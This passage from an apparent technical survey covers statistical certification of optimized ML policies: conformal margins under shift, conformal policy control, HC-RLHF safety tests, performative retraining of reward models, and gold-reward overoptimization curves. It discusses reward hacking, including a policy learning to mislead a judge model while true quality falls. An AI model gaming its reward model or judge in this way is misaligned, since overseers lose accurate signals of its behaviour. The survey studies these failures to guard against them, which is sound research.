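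Thind and colleagues tested whether such losses occur outside a hand-built example, using three simulated systems: a methane reactor that must produce enough benzene, a chemical plant that must produce enough product, and a water network that must keep up its pressure. They solved 200 optimization problems in each of five runs per system. The returned designs violated the true constraint 49%, 37% and 51% of the time without a margin, and 49%, 35% and 49% of the time with a 90% conformal margin. The same margins covered 89% to 94% of random designs.

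A second study, on the reactor and the chemical plant, measured coverage directly in 30 runs. Coverage of random designs was always between 89.5% and 99%, but coverage of the designs the optimizer returned fell below 90% in 26 runs and was 17% in the worst. To test whether this was only because the surrogate is less accurate near the edge of what it accepts, where optimizers tend to stop, Thind and colleagues measured coverage of random designs equally close to the edge. In almost every run, the margin covered these more often than the returned designs, by 12 to 70 percentage points. When they added a penalty that pulled the optimizer back towards a point well inside the accepted region, coverage of the returned designs rose to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

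Widening the margin from a nominal 90% to 99% let one type of surrogate cover its returned designs, but made their objective values 20% to 26% worse. The other type, a neural network, still fell short of its target by 3 to 23 percentage points.

### Reweighting the held-out cases

Tibshirani and colleagues repair coverage under ordinary covariate shift by counting each held-out error in proportion to its density ratio w. A case that has become three times more likely counts three times as much, and the margin becomes a weighted quantile. The new case x also receives a weight, and because nobody knows its error yet, the method treats that error as infinite. The infinite error's share of the total weight is

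w(x) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

This share can make the guarantee useless for an optimized policy. Density ratios average 1 over the old distribution, so the ratios of 99 held-out cases add up to about 99. If the new output has become more than 11 times more likely, the infinite error has more than 10% of the weight and the 90% margin is infinite. Coverage is then certain only because an infinite margin excludes nothing. A finite 90% margin requires about nine held-out cases per unit of the new output's density ratio. Best-of-16, whose ratio never exceeds 16, needs about 144 labelled responses. The flawed output in the earlier worked example became 890 times more likely at β = 1, so a finite margin for it needs about 8,000 labelled responses.

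The method works well when the ratios are moderate. Tibshirani and colleagues tried it on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test cases, weighting them by an exponential function of two inputs, which is the same kind of tilt that KL-penalized training applies to responses. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% margins covered 82.2% of the resampled cases on average, and margins weighted with the true ratios covered 90.8%.

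Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested a larger shift on a robot's world model, which predicts what the robot's camera will see after an action. They used a released model, which they kept fixed, and 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm. To imitate a change of policy, they drew the calibration cases mainly from small movements and the test cases mainly from large ones, on which the model makes bigger errors. Each calibration set had 500 cases drawn with replacement, and the table shows average coverage over 50 repetitions at a nominal level of 90%.

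| Shift strength | Ordinary margin | Weighted margin | Weights capped at 5 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Mittal and Gupta estimated the weights without using outcomes from the new distribution. They trained a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a case probability h of being new, the case's estimated density ratio is h/(1 − h). They also proved that imperfect weights lower coverage by at most the total variation distance between the real new distribution and the one the weights imply. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It was below 1% for the learned weights. Capping the weights at 5 increased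 the distance, because the capped weights imply a smaller shift than the real one. With the cap, coverage fell to 83.8% at the strongest shift.

The effective sample size is roughly the number of cases divided by the mean squared density ratio, the same quantity that appears in the change-of-measure bound. At the strongest shift, 500 cases had an effective sample size of only 73. In the earlier example of a 200-token response, the mean squared ratio was about 17,000, so with 500 labelled responses the margin would effectively depend on one or two of them.

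The robot study had favourable conditions. Old and new cases came from the same 192 recordings, so every new case could have appeared in the old data with the same outcome. The density ratio depended only on the size of the movement, and the classifier had the right mathematical form for it. A language model policy has to meet the same conditions without these advantages. Its responses must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data, and people must judge a given response as they did before. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) adds that the density ratio must be known exactly or approximated well.

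Developers can calculate the ratio for responses from the probabilities that the old and new policies assign to them, which is an advantage over most other applications. This requires access to the policy that generated the calibration responses. Ackermann and colleagues, who retrain reward models with the same kind of weights, name this requirement as a limitation of their method, since preference data collected from other models may not include these probabilities. There is no formula for prompts, so developers have to estimate the ratio from samples of old and new use.

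If the calibration data also influence the policy, fixed weights no longer suffice, and Fannjiang and colleagues derive the correct ones. The weight for each held-out case depends on how likely the optimizer would have been to choose that case if the model had been trained on all the other cases, including the new one with an assumed label. The weights must be recalculated for every label under consideration. This is feasible for a small regression model of protein fitness, but for RLHF it would require knowing which policies would have resulted from many slightly different datasets.

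Sometimes no valid weights exist. An optimizer searching for the cheapest acceptable design usually stops exactly at the limit set by the surrogate constraint, which engineers then call active. In the unit square, all returned designs lie on the line v = 0.1, and a random design has zero probability of landing on that line, so the old data contain nothing to reweight. Thind and colleagues prove that no valid weights exist whenever the surrogate's errors have a continuous distribution and the constraint is active, as long as any further correction to the margin doesn't depend on the calibration sample. The constraint need not be active every time. In their certification experiments it was active for 64% of the reactor designs and 70% of the chemical plant designs, which is enough to rule out valid weights.

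The theorem does not apply directly to language models, because their responses are discrete and usually have nonzero probability under the reference policy. But a similar problem arises in practice. If a policy always gives the highest-scoring response to a prompt, the density ratio for that response is 1 divided by its probability under the reference policy. For a long response, this ratio is so large that no realistic calibration set gives a finite margin.

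### Limiting the policy to what old data can certify

Since large density ratios are what defeats reweighting, one can also choose the policy so that they stay manageable. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy π₀ whose expected loss the developer already knows to be at most some tolerated level α. They have a sample of its outputs together with the true loss of each, such as whether the output actually violated a constraint. Given an optimized policy π, they cap its probabilities at c times those of the safe policy and rescale them to add up to 1:

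π_c(y | x) ∝ min(π(y | x), c · π₀(y | x))

A very small c gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimized policy. The algorithm starts from a value that practically gives the safe policy and raises c gradually. At each step it computes the weighted average loss, counting the next, still unseen output as if it had the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. It keeps the last cap before this average exceeds α. Simply estimating the loss at many caps by reweighting the safe policy's data, then taking the largest cap that looks acceptable, would again produce the winner's curse, because this method tends to select caps whose loss the data happen to understate.

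The earlier worked example, in which optimization at β = 1 raises the share of flawed outputs from 0.1% to 89%, shows why the unseen output matters. Suppose a developer tolerates a 10% rate of flawed outputs and has 500 labelled responses from the reference policy. There is about a 61% chance that none of them has the flaw, in which case the observed loss is zero at every cap. The unseen output alone then brings the weighted average loss to 10% when the cap c reaches about 6, where 5% of outputs are flawed. If one of the 500 responses has the flaw, the algorithm stops at a cap of about 3, where 3% of outputs are flawed. The developer can find the largest weight without recognizing the flaw, because the optimized policy produces the flawed output so often that a few samples reveal its density ratio.

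Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε limits the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration case replaces another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.109. The theorem assumes that the safe policy really is safe, that the safe and optimized policies can produce the same outputs, and that the prompts keep their distribution. It also assumes exact weights. These are too expensive to compute over several rounds of optimization, so the implemented version treats all earlier policies as a single mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples.

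In one experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for an artificial task that imitates protein design, where some sequences are infeasible, and was trained on the results in successive rounds of DPO. The share of infeasible proposals rose above 80% when it was not capped. The algorithm kept the share under control when a cap was set, and caps above 60% even led to slightly better sequences than unrestricted optimization, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. Nobody would accept caps that high for harmful responses.

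Conformal policy control certifies the true loss of a new policy without any labels from that policy, but it restricts the policy to what the old labels can support. The guarantee is an average over prompts and calibration samples, so it doesn't apply to any particular prompt.

### Testing what the optimizer returns

Thind and colleagues take their calibration data from the designs the optimizer returns, so they don't need reweighting. Their method, selected-risk calibration, requires checking a sample of those designs with the slow simulator before the surrogate goes into regular use.

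The engineers draw objectives at random from those they expect to meet. They prepare several margins, some constant and some wider where the surrogate is less certain, and adjust them so that each reduces performance by the same amount. They run the optimizer with each margin on 300 objectives, choose the margin with the fewest violations, and keep it fixed. Then they run the optimizer on 300 new objectives and count the violations again. From this count they calculate an upper confidence bound on the selected risk, and certify the margin only if the bound is below their target.

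The experiments set a target of 12%. Because they tested 40 margins, each margin had to pass a stricter individual test, which allowed at most 19 violations in 300, or 6.3%. The theorem then guarantees, with probability at least 95%, that no certified margin has a selected risk above 12%. The guarantee holds regardless of the surrogate's accuracy and does not rely on comparing returned designs with random ones, because every tested case is a returned design.

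Thind and colleagues checked 30 of the margins on another 200 objectives each. The 22 certified margins had violation rates of at most 5%, and the 8 rejected ones had rates between 13% and 20%. Certifying all 40 again with new objectives changed one decision. Choosing and certifying each margin took 1,800 simulator runs. The certificate applies only to the tested optimizer and mix of objectives. Even starting the same optimizer from a different number of points can change its designs, and engineers would then have to repeat the test.

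The argument carries over to a language model if people can judge its answers. Developers would sample prompts, let the finished policy respond, and count the harmful responses. If none of 300 responses were harmful, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the harmful share is below 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million responses, all harmless. Direct testing is therefore practical for common failures but not for very rare ones, and any further training invalidates the result.

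### When a learned model scores the test

High-confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, also tests the finished policy, but with a learned cost model instead of the simulator that Thind and colleagues use. This makes large tests easy to run, but the certificate then applies to cost as the learned model scores it.

The algorithm divides its data into a part for training and a part for the safety test. In training, the policy maximizes a helpfulness reward while its average cost, plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the cost, has to stay below a threshold τ. The multiple is deliberately large, because training compares many versions of the policy on the same data and can settle on one that merely looks safe. The safety test then computes the cost of m responses, with mean C̄ and standard deviation s, and forms the upper bound

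U = C̄ + t · s / √m

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. If U is at most τ, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. With 4,000 test cases, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.10 above the measured mean.

A policy with a mean cost above τ passes the test with probability at most δ. Such a policy passes only if the confidence bound on its mean cost is at most τ, which puts the bound below the mean. A valid bound falls below the mean with probability at most δ. This holds however far the policy has moved from the reference policy, because the test applies to the optimized policy.

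The t distribution gives a valid bound only if the average of the measured costs is normally distributed. With thousands of cases, this is usually approximately true, though a few extreme costs could make the approximation poor. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires known limits on the cost instead of normality. If costs could range over 40 points, that version would add 0.68 to the mean in the example above instead of 0.10. Both versions also require a stable prompt distribution.

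The result also depends on where the tested responses come from, which the paper leaves unclear. The algorithm as written scores prompt-response pairs from the safety dataset, but another passage describes the dataset as consisting of prompts. The proof treats the average score as an unbiased estimate of the candidate policy's mean cost, which is true only if that policy generated the responses. If the responses came with the dataset, every candidate would get the same test result. The theorem therefore holds if the candidate generates a new response to each held-out prompt, which Chittepu and colleagues probably intend but never state.

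To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using resampled training sets of 1,000 cases and δ = 0.1. None of the 30 policies had a mean cost above the threshold on a large held-out dataset. If the runs were independent, the failure rate is below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the promised limit of 10%. All 30 candidates also passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. They also compared HC-RLHF with an earlier method, Safe RLHF, on a 3-billion-parameter model, running each setting only once. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds they tried, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

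The certified score differs from actual harm by the cost model's error:

mean harm = mean cost score + mean of (harm − cost score),

with all averages taken over the released policy's responses. The safety test limits only the first term on the right. The second is the cost model's error on the policy-induced distribution, and nothing in the algorithm measures it. Training has already pushed the score down, and held-out prompts do not reveal whether harm fell with it, because the same cost model scores the answers to them.

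The threshold is also hard to interpret. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, so that zero marks the boundary between them. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out and train on comparisons alone. Adding 5 to every cost would therefore leave the fit to the data unchanged, but it could make a passing policy fail.

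An outside check of Safe RLHF's cost model suggests that the error can be large. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a competing cost model, tested both models on a benchmark containing harmless prompts with alarming words. On the responses of two policies, the Safe RLHF model scored 0.07 and 0.32, while the competing model scored 0.91 and 0.96. The Safe RLHF model scored low because it reacted to keywords and misjudged most of the harmless prompts. Such false alarms would make a safety test too strict. The model also missed some unsafe responses. Of the 94 responses it marked as safe in a separate sample, an expert judged 8 unsafe. HC-RLHF trains its own cost model, so these rates do not carry over to it, but they show that a cost score and a human verdict can differ widely.

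Chittepu and colleagues have some evidence that doesn't rely on the cost model. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged the responses of their 3-billion-parameter Llama model less harmful than those of Safe RLHF in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. This supports the claim that the method improves safety, but the statistical guarantee doesn't cover this result. To get a guarantee about harm itself, developers could replace the cost scores in the final test with human ratings of the same responses. The theorem would apply unchanged, and a few thousand ratings would be enough for a useful bound on the average rating.

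### Recalibrating while the policy changes

Each of these certificates applies to one finished policy, but two methods from 2026 recalibrate during training. Both build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely.

*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi et al., 2026) uses conformal prediction to decide how many responses to sample for each prompt. After a few samples, it forms a set of plausible answers calibrated to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, and it stops sampling once the set contains only one answer. Every 50 training steps, it recalibrates using the current policy's responses to 200 questions with known answers. On six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, coverage on test questions stayed within 0.9 percentage points of its target, and training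 needed 49% to 70% fewer responses than standard GRPO with 32 per prompt.

These certificates concern sets of answers, and the method needs a program that can verify each answer, so the policy has no reward model to exploit. The theorem also covers a fixed policy and fresh calibration data, but the training runs reused the same questions and set the target rate from the same responses. Fayyazi and colleagues describe a corrected procedure with separate data, but their reported results come from the original one. Recalibrating on one kind of question also does not protect coverage when the prompts change. After calibration on grade-school mathematics with a target of 88%, coverage was 87.9% on the same kind of problem and 70.4% on graduate-level science questions.

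*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks where most prompts have no answer key. A language model judges each response, and the method turns its judgment into an interval that should contain the true reward 90% of the time. The labelled calibration data come from the policy before it was trained on unlabelled prompts. At each later step, the method samples new responses, trains a classifier to distinguish them from the old ones, and reweights the calibration errors as Mittal and Gupta do, without needing new labels. In a toy task with a small GPT-2 model, the intervals contained the true reward about 93% of the time over all of training.

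To keep the weights stable, Lee and colleagues compare short summaries of the judge's assessment, which take only a limited number of values, instead of whole responses. This avoids the enormous density ratios of long responses, but it requires that responses with the same summary have about the same distribution of true rewards before and after optimization. A policy that learns to mislead the judge breaks this requirement. If it finds worse responses that leave the judge's assessment unchanged, the weights and therefore the intervals stay the same while the true reward falls.

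## Theory: performative stability and retraining to a fixed point

When a policy starts producing responses unlike those in its reward model's training data, developers can label some of the new responses and retrain the reward model on them. But optimizing the policy against the retrained model changes the responses again. Performative prediction, a branch of learning theory, studies whether this loop converges and what properties the model it converges to has.

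### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that considers an applicant likely to default, for example, charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Each model, with parameters φ, therefore has its own data distribution D(φ), which describes the cases and outcomes that arise once people act on its predictions. Perdomo and colleagues call the rule that assigns D(φ) to φ the distribution map. The performative risk of a model is its average loss ℓ on the data it produces:

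PR(φ) = E[ℓ(z; φ)], with examples z drawn from D(φ)

A model φ is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that it would itself produce. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(φ), the data that φ produces.

The stable and optimal models can differ even in simple cases. Suppose a model predicts that an event has probability 0.5 + φ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2φ because a higher prediction makes the event more likely. Under squared loss, the stable value of φ is 0.25. The model then predicts 75%, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal value is 1/3, where the model predicts 83% and the event happens 77% of the time. The optimal model is overconfident, but it has a slightly lower loss (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it pushes the event closer to certainty, which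 makes it easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call this second route to a low loss "steering", as opposed to "learning". They point out that developers can check stability but generally not optimality. To check stability, developers collect data under the current model, fit a new model to that data, and see whether the new model does better. The same data don't show how another model would perform after deployment.

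### The retraining theorem

Retraining replaces the current model with the one that fits its data best, deploys the new model, and repeats. A stable model is a fixed point of this process. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model under three conditions:

- **Joint smoothness.** The gradient of the loss with respect to φ changes by at most λ times the change in the example or in φ.
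- **Strong convexity.** As a function of φ, the loss curves upward in every direction at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ, so it has a single minimum.
- **Limited sensitivity.** Changing φ by some distance moves the data distribution by at most ε times that distance, and ε is less than γ/λ. The shift in the data is the earth mover's distance, the average distance one must carry probability to turn one distribution into the other.

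To see why these conditions are enough, suppose two models are a distance Δ apart. Their data distributions are at most εΔ apart, so by smoothness the average gradients under the two distributions differ by at most λεΔ. By strong convexity, this difference can move the minimum by at most λεΔ/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ελ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same fixed point from any starting model. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable model by a factor of about 1,000.

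In the simplest case, a model predicts a single number φ and the outcome is 1 + εφ. Under squared loss, λ and γ are equal, so the threshold is ε = 1, and each round of retraining replaces φ with 1 + εφ. Starting from φ = 0 with ε = 0.5, the predictions are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, and they converge to 2. From the same start with ε = 1.2, they are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, reach about 26 after ten rounds, and keep growing. A stable point still exists at −5, because 1 + 1.2 × (−5) = −5, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts exactly there.

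Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. Without strong convexity, it can fail even when the sensitivity is tiny. Suppose the loss is yφ, with φ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εφ. If φ starts at 1, y is positive, so retraining sets φ to −1. This makes y negative, so the next round sets φ back to 1, and retraining alternates between the two values forever for any ε > 0.

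A further theorem limits the distance between stable and optimal models. If the loss changes by at most K times the change in an example, every stable model lies within 2Kε/γ of every optimal one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this bound can be too loose to be useful. In its example, the data consist of the single value z = εφ, and the loss is γφ²/2 − λzφ. With γ = λ = 1 and ε = 0.75, each round multiplies φ by 0.75, so retraining converges to 0. But the performative risk is −0.25φ², which is highest at 0, so retraining converges to the worst possible model even though all the conditions of the retraining theorem hold. If φ can range from −10 to 10, the bound is 15. No model is more than 10 away from the stable one, so the bound excludes none.

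### Reward models in the loop

Wolf and colleagues apply this framework to RLHF in an appendix. The reward model's parameters determine the policy that optimization produces, and that policy's labelled responses become the reward model's next training data. They conclude that a policy does not overoptimize a stable reward model, because retraining on the policy's responses would leave that model unchanged. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) similarly treats the loop as a game in which the reward model refits to data that the policy induces.

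They don't expect the retraining theorem to apply, however, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the optimal policy. The size of this effect depends on the KL penalty β. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, the optimal policy gives the first a probability of σ(d/β) relative to the second, where d is the difference between their scores. Near d = 0, a small change in d changes this probability by 1/(4β) times as much. The factor is 2.5 at β = 0.1 and 2,500 at β = 0.0001, the value in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues. Without a penalty, the optimal policy switches to another response as soon as that response has the highest score, so no finite ε bounds the map's sensitivity. Real training usually stops short of the optimal policy, which makes the switch less abrupt.

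Strong convexity fails as well. Comparisons don't fix the absolute level of rewards, so the Bradley-Terry loss is flat in one direction. In a neural network, swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the scores, so the loss can have many separate minima. A quadratic penalty on the parameters restores strong convexity for a reward model that is linear in fixed features, but not for neural networks in general. A weak penalty makes γ small, which lowers the sensitivity that the theorem allows. Smoothness can fail too, since the gradient of a network with piecewise-linear units jumps where a unit switches on.

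If a small change in the reward model can change the policy abruptly, retraining may never converge. Suppose people prefer medium-length answers, and the reward model's only parameter is a bonus per word. A positive bonus leads the policy to write the longest answers it can. Among these answers, people prefer the shorter ones, so retraining makes the bonus negative. The policy then writes the shortest answers it can, among which people prefer the longer ones, so retraining makes the bonus positive again. Each reward model fits its training data as well as a per-word bonus can, but misranks the answers of the policy optimized against it.

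A KL penalty makes the change in policy gradual, which helps ensure that a stable model exists but not necessarily that retraining converges to it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists for any finite sensitivity if the loss is convex and continuous and the possible parameters form a closed, bounded set. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a stable model becomes PPAD-hard once ελ/γ exceeds 1 by a small margin. It is then at least as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, for which no efficient algorithm is known.

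### A stable reward model with a poor policy

Even if retraining reaches a fixed point, the policy may be worse than it could be. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, worth 1 and 2, but the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The policy always gives the higher-scoring answer, A. People rate A at 1, and retraining lowers its score to 1. B's score stays at 0.5 because the new data don't include B. A still scores higher, so the policy keeps giving A, and further rounds change nothing.

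This reward model is stable and has zero error on every response the policy gives. It is also performatively optimal, since no model can have a loss below zero. Yet the policy earns 1 when it could earn 2. Stability and optimality in this theory concern how well the reward model predicts the data that result from its use, not how good those data are. Testing the model's accuracy on the policy's own responses would not reveal the problem either.

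Retraining corrects A's score because the policy produces A. In general, overrated answers end up in the training data, but underrated ones can be missing from it indefinitely. If B's score had started at 1.2, it would have been the higher one once A's fell to 1, and the policy would have produced B. If retraining used comparisons instead of numerical ratings, even A's score would stay wrong, because comparing A with itself gives no information about its value.

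The opposite arrangement, in which the policy gives only B and the model underrates A, is also stable. The retraining theorem allows only one stable model, but its conditions fail here because the loss doesn't depend on the score of an answer that never appears, and the policy changes abruptly when the ranking changes.

Some randomness in the policy can move it out of the worse arrangement. Suppose both answers are equally likely under the reference policy, and β is 0.1. The ideal policy gives B about once in 22,000 responses at first, and about once in 150 after retraining has lowered A's score to 1. If developers label 1,000 responses per round, the second round almost certainly includes B. Retraining then raises B's score to 2, and the policy switches to B. With β at 0.05, B would still appear only once in 22,000 responses after A's score is corrected, and it would take about 22 more rounds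 on average for B to be labeled. A lower penalty lets the policy get more reward when the reward model is correct, but it also makes errors in the reward model harder to correct.

### Stability without conditions on the feedback

The retraining theorem does not apply to reward models, mainly because it assumes a limit on how strongly a model influences its data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes this limit by allowing a mixture of models, from which developers pick one at random for each prediction. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the pooled data that the mixture produces.

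Their theorem relies on regret, the total loss of a sequence of models minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round shrinks to zero, even if an opponent chooses each round's loss after seeing the model. Farina and Perdomo prove that a uniform mixture of all the models such an algorithm produces is stable up to the algorithm's average regret. The mixture's excess loss over any fixed model consists of regret and sampling noise, and the noise averages to zero because the algorithm chooses each model before seeing the resulting example. Since the regret bound holds even against an opponent, it holds however people or policies react.

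One such algorithm retrains on all past data instead of only the latest, and works if the loss is strongly convex. Another, online gradient descent, takes a small step after each example and works for any convex loss with bounded gradients and a bounded set of parameters. Earlier guarantees for retraining on finite samples needed a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, which these algorithms avoid.

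In the bonus-per-word example, retraining on all past data moves the bonus towards zero. No other fixed bonus fits the pooled data better, so the mixture becomes stable. But without a KL penalty, even a tiny bonus leads to the longest or the shortest answers, so the policy keeps switching between them and never gives the medium-length answers people like best. In the example with A and B, the model that has settled on A is already stable by itself, so it also meets the new definition. Removing the conditions on the feedback makes stability much easier to reach, but it doesn't make the policy explore.

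The regret bounds that Farina and Perdomo use require a convex loss, which remains a problem for neural reward models. The number of deployments is another obstacle. For convex losses, their bound on the mixture's remaining disadvantage is 1.5 · G · W/√T after T deployments, where G is the largest gradient and W is the width of the set of parameters. If G · W is 1, reducing the bound to 0.01 takes 22,500 deployments, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds. In RLHF, each deployment would mean training a new policy and labelling its responses.

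A follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), reduces the number of deployments with an algorithm that repeatedly cuts the set of candidate models roughly in half. To get within a gap of η, the algorithm needs on the order of d · log(1/η) deployments, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. This is a large improvement for a model with a few parameters, but no practical help for a reward model with 70 million.

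The same paper shows that the new algorithm's mixtures satisfy a slightly stronger form of stability. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex and ελ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of all the models in such a mixture gives a single stable model. This result covers the case ελ/γ = 1, which the original theorem excludes.

Mixtures achieve less when policies also change the environment in which they act, as when a recommendation system changes its users' habits. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability for this case. Both compare the deployed policies with an alternative policy in the environments the deployed policies created. Local stability weights each situation by how often the deployed policy reaches it, while global stability weights it by how often the alternative would.

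Mandal proves that a simple learning algorithm finds locally stable mixtures without any conditions on the environment. Global stability is not always possible. In one constructed environment, a chain of states with a reward only in a final state, local stability is exactly achievable, but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. If policies can change the environment's transitions only to a limited degree, global stability is achievable up to a gap that grows with that degree. When a language model writes a single response, each token extends the text, so the policy does not affect the transitions. In a conversation, the policy can affect them, because users may reply differently once they have adapted to it.

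### What retraining converges to under strong feedback

Farina and Perdomo show that a stable mixture exists, but not what its models predict. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, answers this for a more specific form of feedback. The average outcome for an item x is

a · q(x) + b · h(x),

where h(x) is the deployed model's prediction and q(x) is a stable signal, such as the item's intrinsic quality, that doesn't depend on the model. The number b measures the strength of the feedback. On a video platform, for instance, watch time depends partly on how good a video is and partly on the platform's own prediction, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently.

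Under squared loss with unlimited data, retraining replaces h with a · q + b · h, so predictions grow without limit if b is greater than 1. Hardt adds a penalty of c times the squared prediction to the loss. Each round then gives (a · q + b · h)/(1 + c), which converges if the size of b is below 1 + c. The limit is

a · q(x) / (1 + c − b)

With positive feedback, the limit is a positive multiple of the stable signal, so the model ranks items by quality even if the feedback is much stronger than the signal. Its predictions are generally wrong, however. In the one-number case with ε = 1.2, retraining with a penalty of c = 1 settles on a prediction of 1.25, but the actual outcome is then 2.5. This model is a fixed point of the penalized training but is not performatively stable under the original loss.

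When feedback is strong, the model that is stable under the original loss can be far worse than the penalized one. For example, with a = 1 and b = 1.2, the unpenalized stable predictions for two answers of quality 1 and 2 are −5 and −10. These match the outcomes exactly but rank the worse answer first. The penalized predictions, 1.25 and 2.5, are half the actual outcomes but rank the answers correctly. They are therefore better for a reward model used only to rank responses, although they would fail a test of accuracy.

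If only the ranking matters, developers can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment. Hardt proves that the rescaled predictions converge to the direction of the stable signal under positive feedback of any strength, unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. Each round, the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal shrinks by a factor of at least (a + b)/b. If the outcome is 90% feedback and 10% quality, the tangent falls to a tenth or less of its initial value after 22 rounds.

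The ranking is guaranteed to hold only if the feedback is equally strong for all items. Without a penalty, an answer with quality 1 and feedback of 0.8 settles at a score of 5, while an answer with quality 2 and no feedback settles at 2. Raters could create such a difference if they grow used to a policy's style and come to rate answers in that style, but not others, more highly.

If human judgement of a response does not depend on the reward model, b is 0, and a single round of unpenalized retraining recovers that judgement exactly. This holds even if the policy greatly changes how often each response appears, because a response's frequency doesn't affect its best-fitting score. The result requires unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to score each response separately. For a less flexible model, the best fit still changes with the policy, as Ackermann and colleagues showed.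 Hardt also assumes that the same set of items can appear under every model. This assumption fails in the example with A and B, where the policy never produces B, so B's score stays wrong.

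## Controlled experiments: proxy reward against a stand-in for the truth

The theorems limit how far a policy's true reward can fall below its proxy reward, but they don't predict when a real policy will start to get worse. To find that out, researchers score the policy on both rewards during optimization, usually using a large reward model (the "gold" reward) in place of the true reward.

### The gold-reward design

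Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their gold reward. This gold model scored pairs of responses to the same prompt and labelled the higher-scoring response as better. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for testing. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, with best-of-n or PPO, and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model. The labels contain no noise, and the gold model supplies both the labels and the final score, so any gap between the two scores comes from what the proxy failed to learn.

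Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, describes a variant that uses human preferences. Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half. It then optimized the policy against only one of the models and used the other as the test. Lambert also distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on held-out data, whereas an overoptimized policy earns higher proxy scores even on prompts outside its training data.

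Researchers usually plot both scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, this divergence depends only on n if no two responses tie. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) derives it as follows. If a response outscores a share u of the initial policy's responses, best-of-n multiplies its probability by n · uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log u over the selected responses is −1/n, so the KL divergence equals the upper bound given earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n.

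### The shape of the curves

In these experiments, gold reward first rises along with the proxy reward, then levels off and falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average gold reward to 0 and the standard deviation of gold scores to 1, and found that two formulas fit the results:

- **Best-of-n:** R(d) = d · (α − β · d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

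Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The peak is at d = α/(2β), where gold reward is α²/(4β). The paper shows its coefficients only in plots, so this example uses round values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Gold reward then peaks at 0.8 when d = 2. That is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or the best of about 147 responses. With 22,000 responses, d is 3 and gold reward falls to 0.6, about what best-of-6 achieves.

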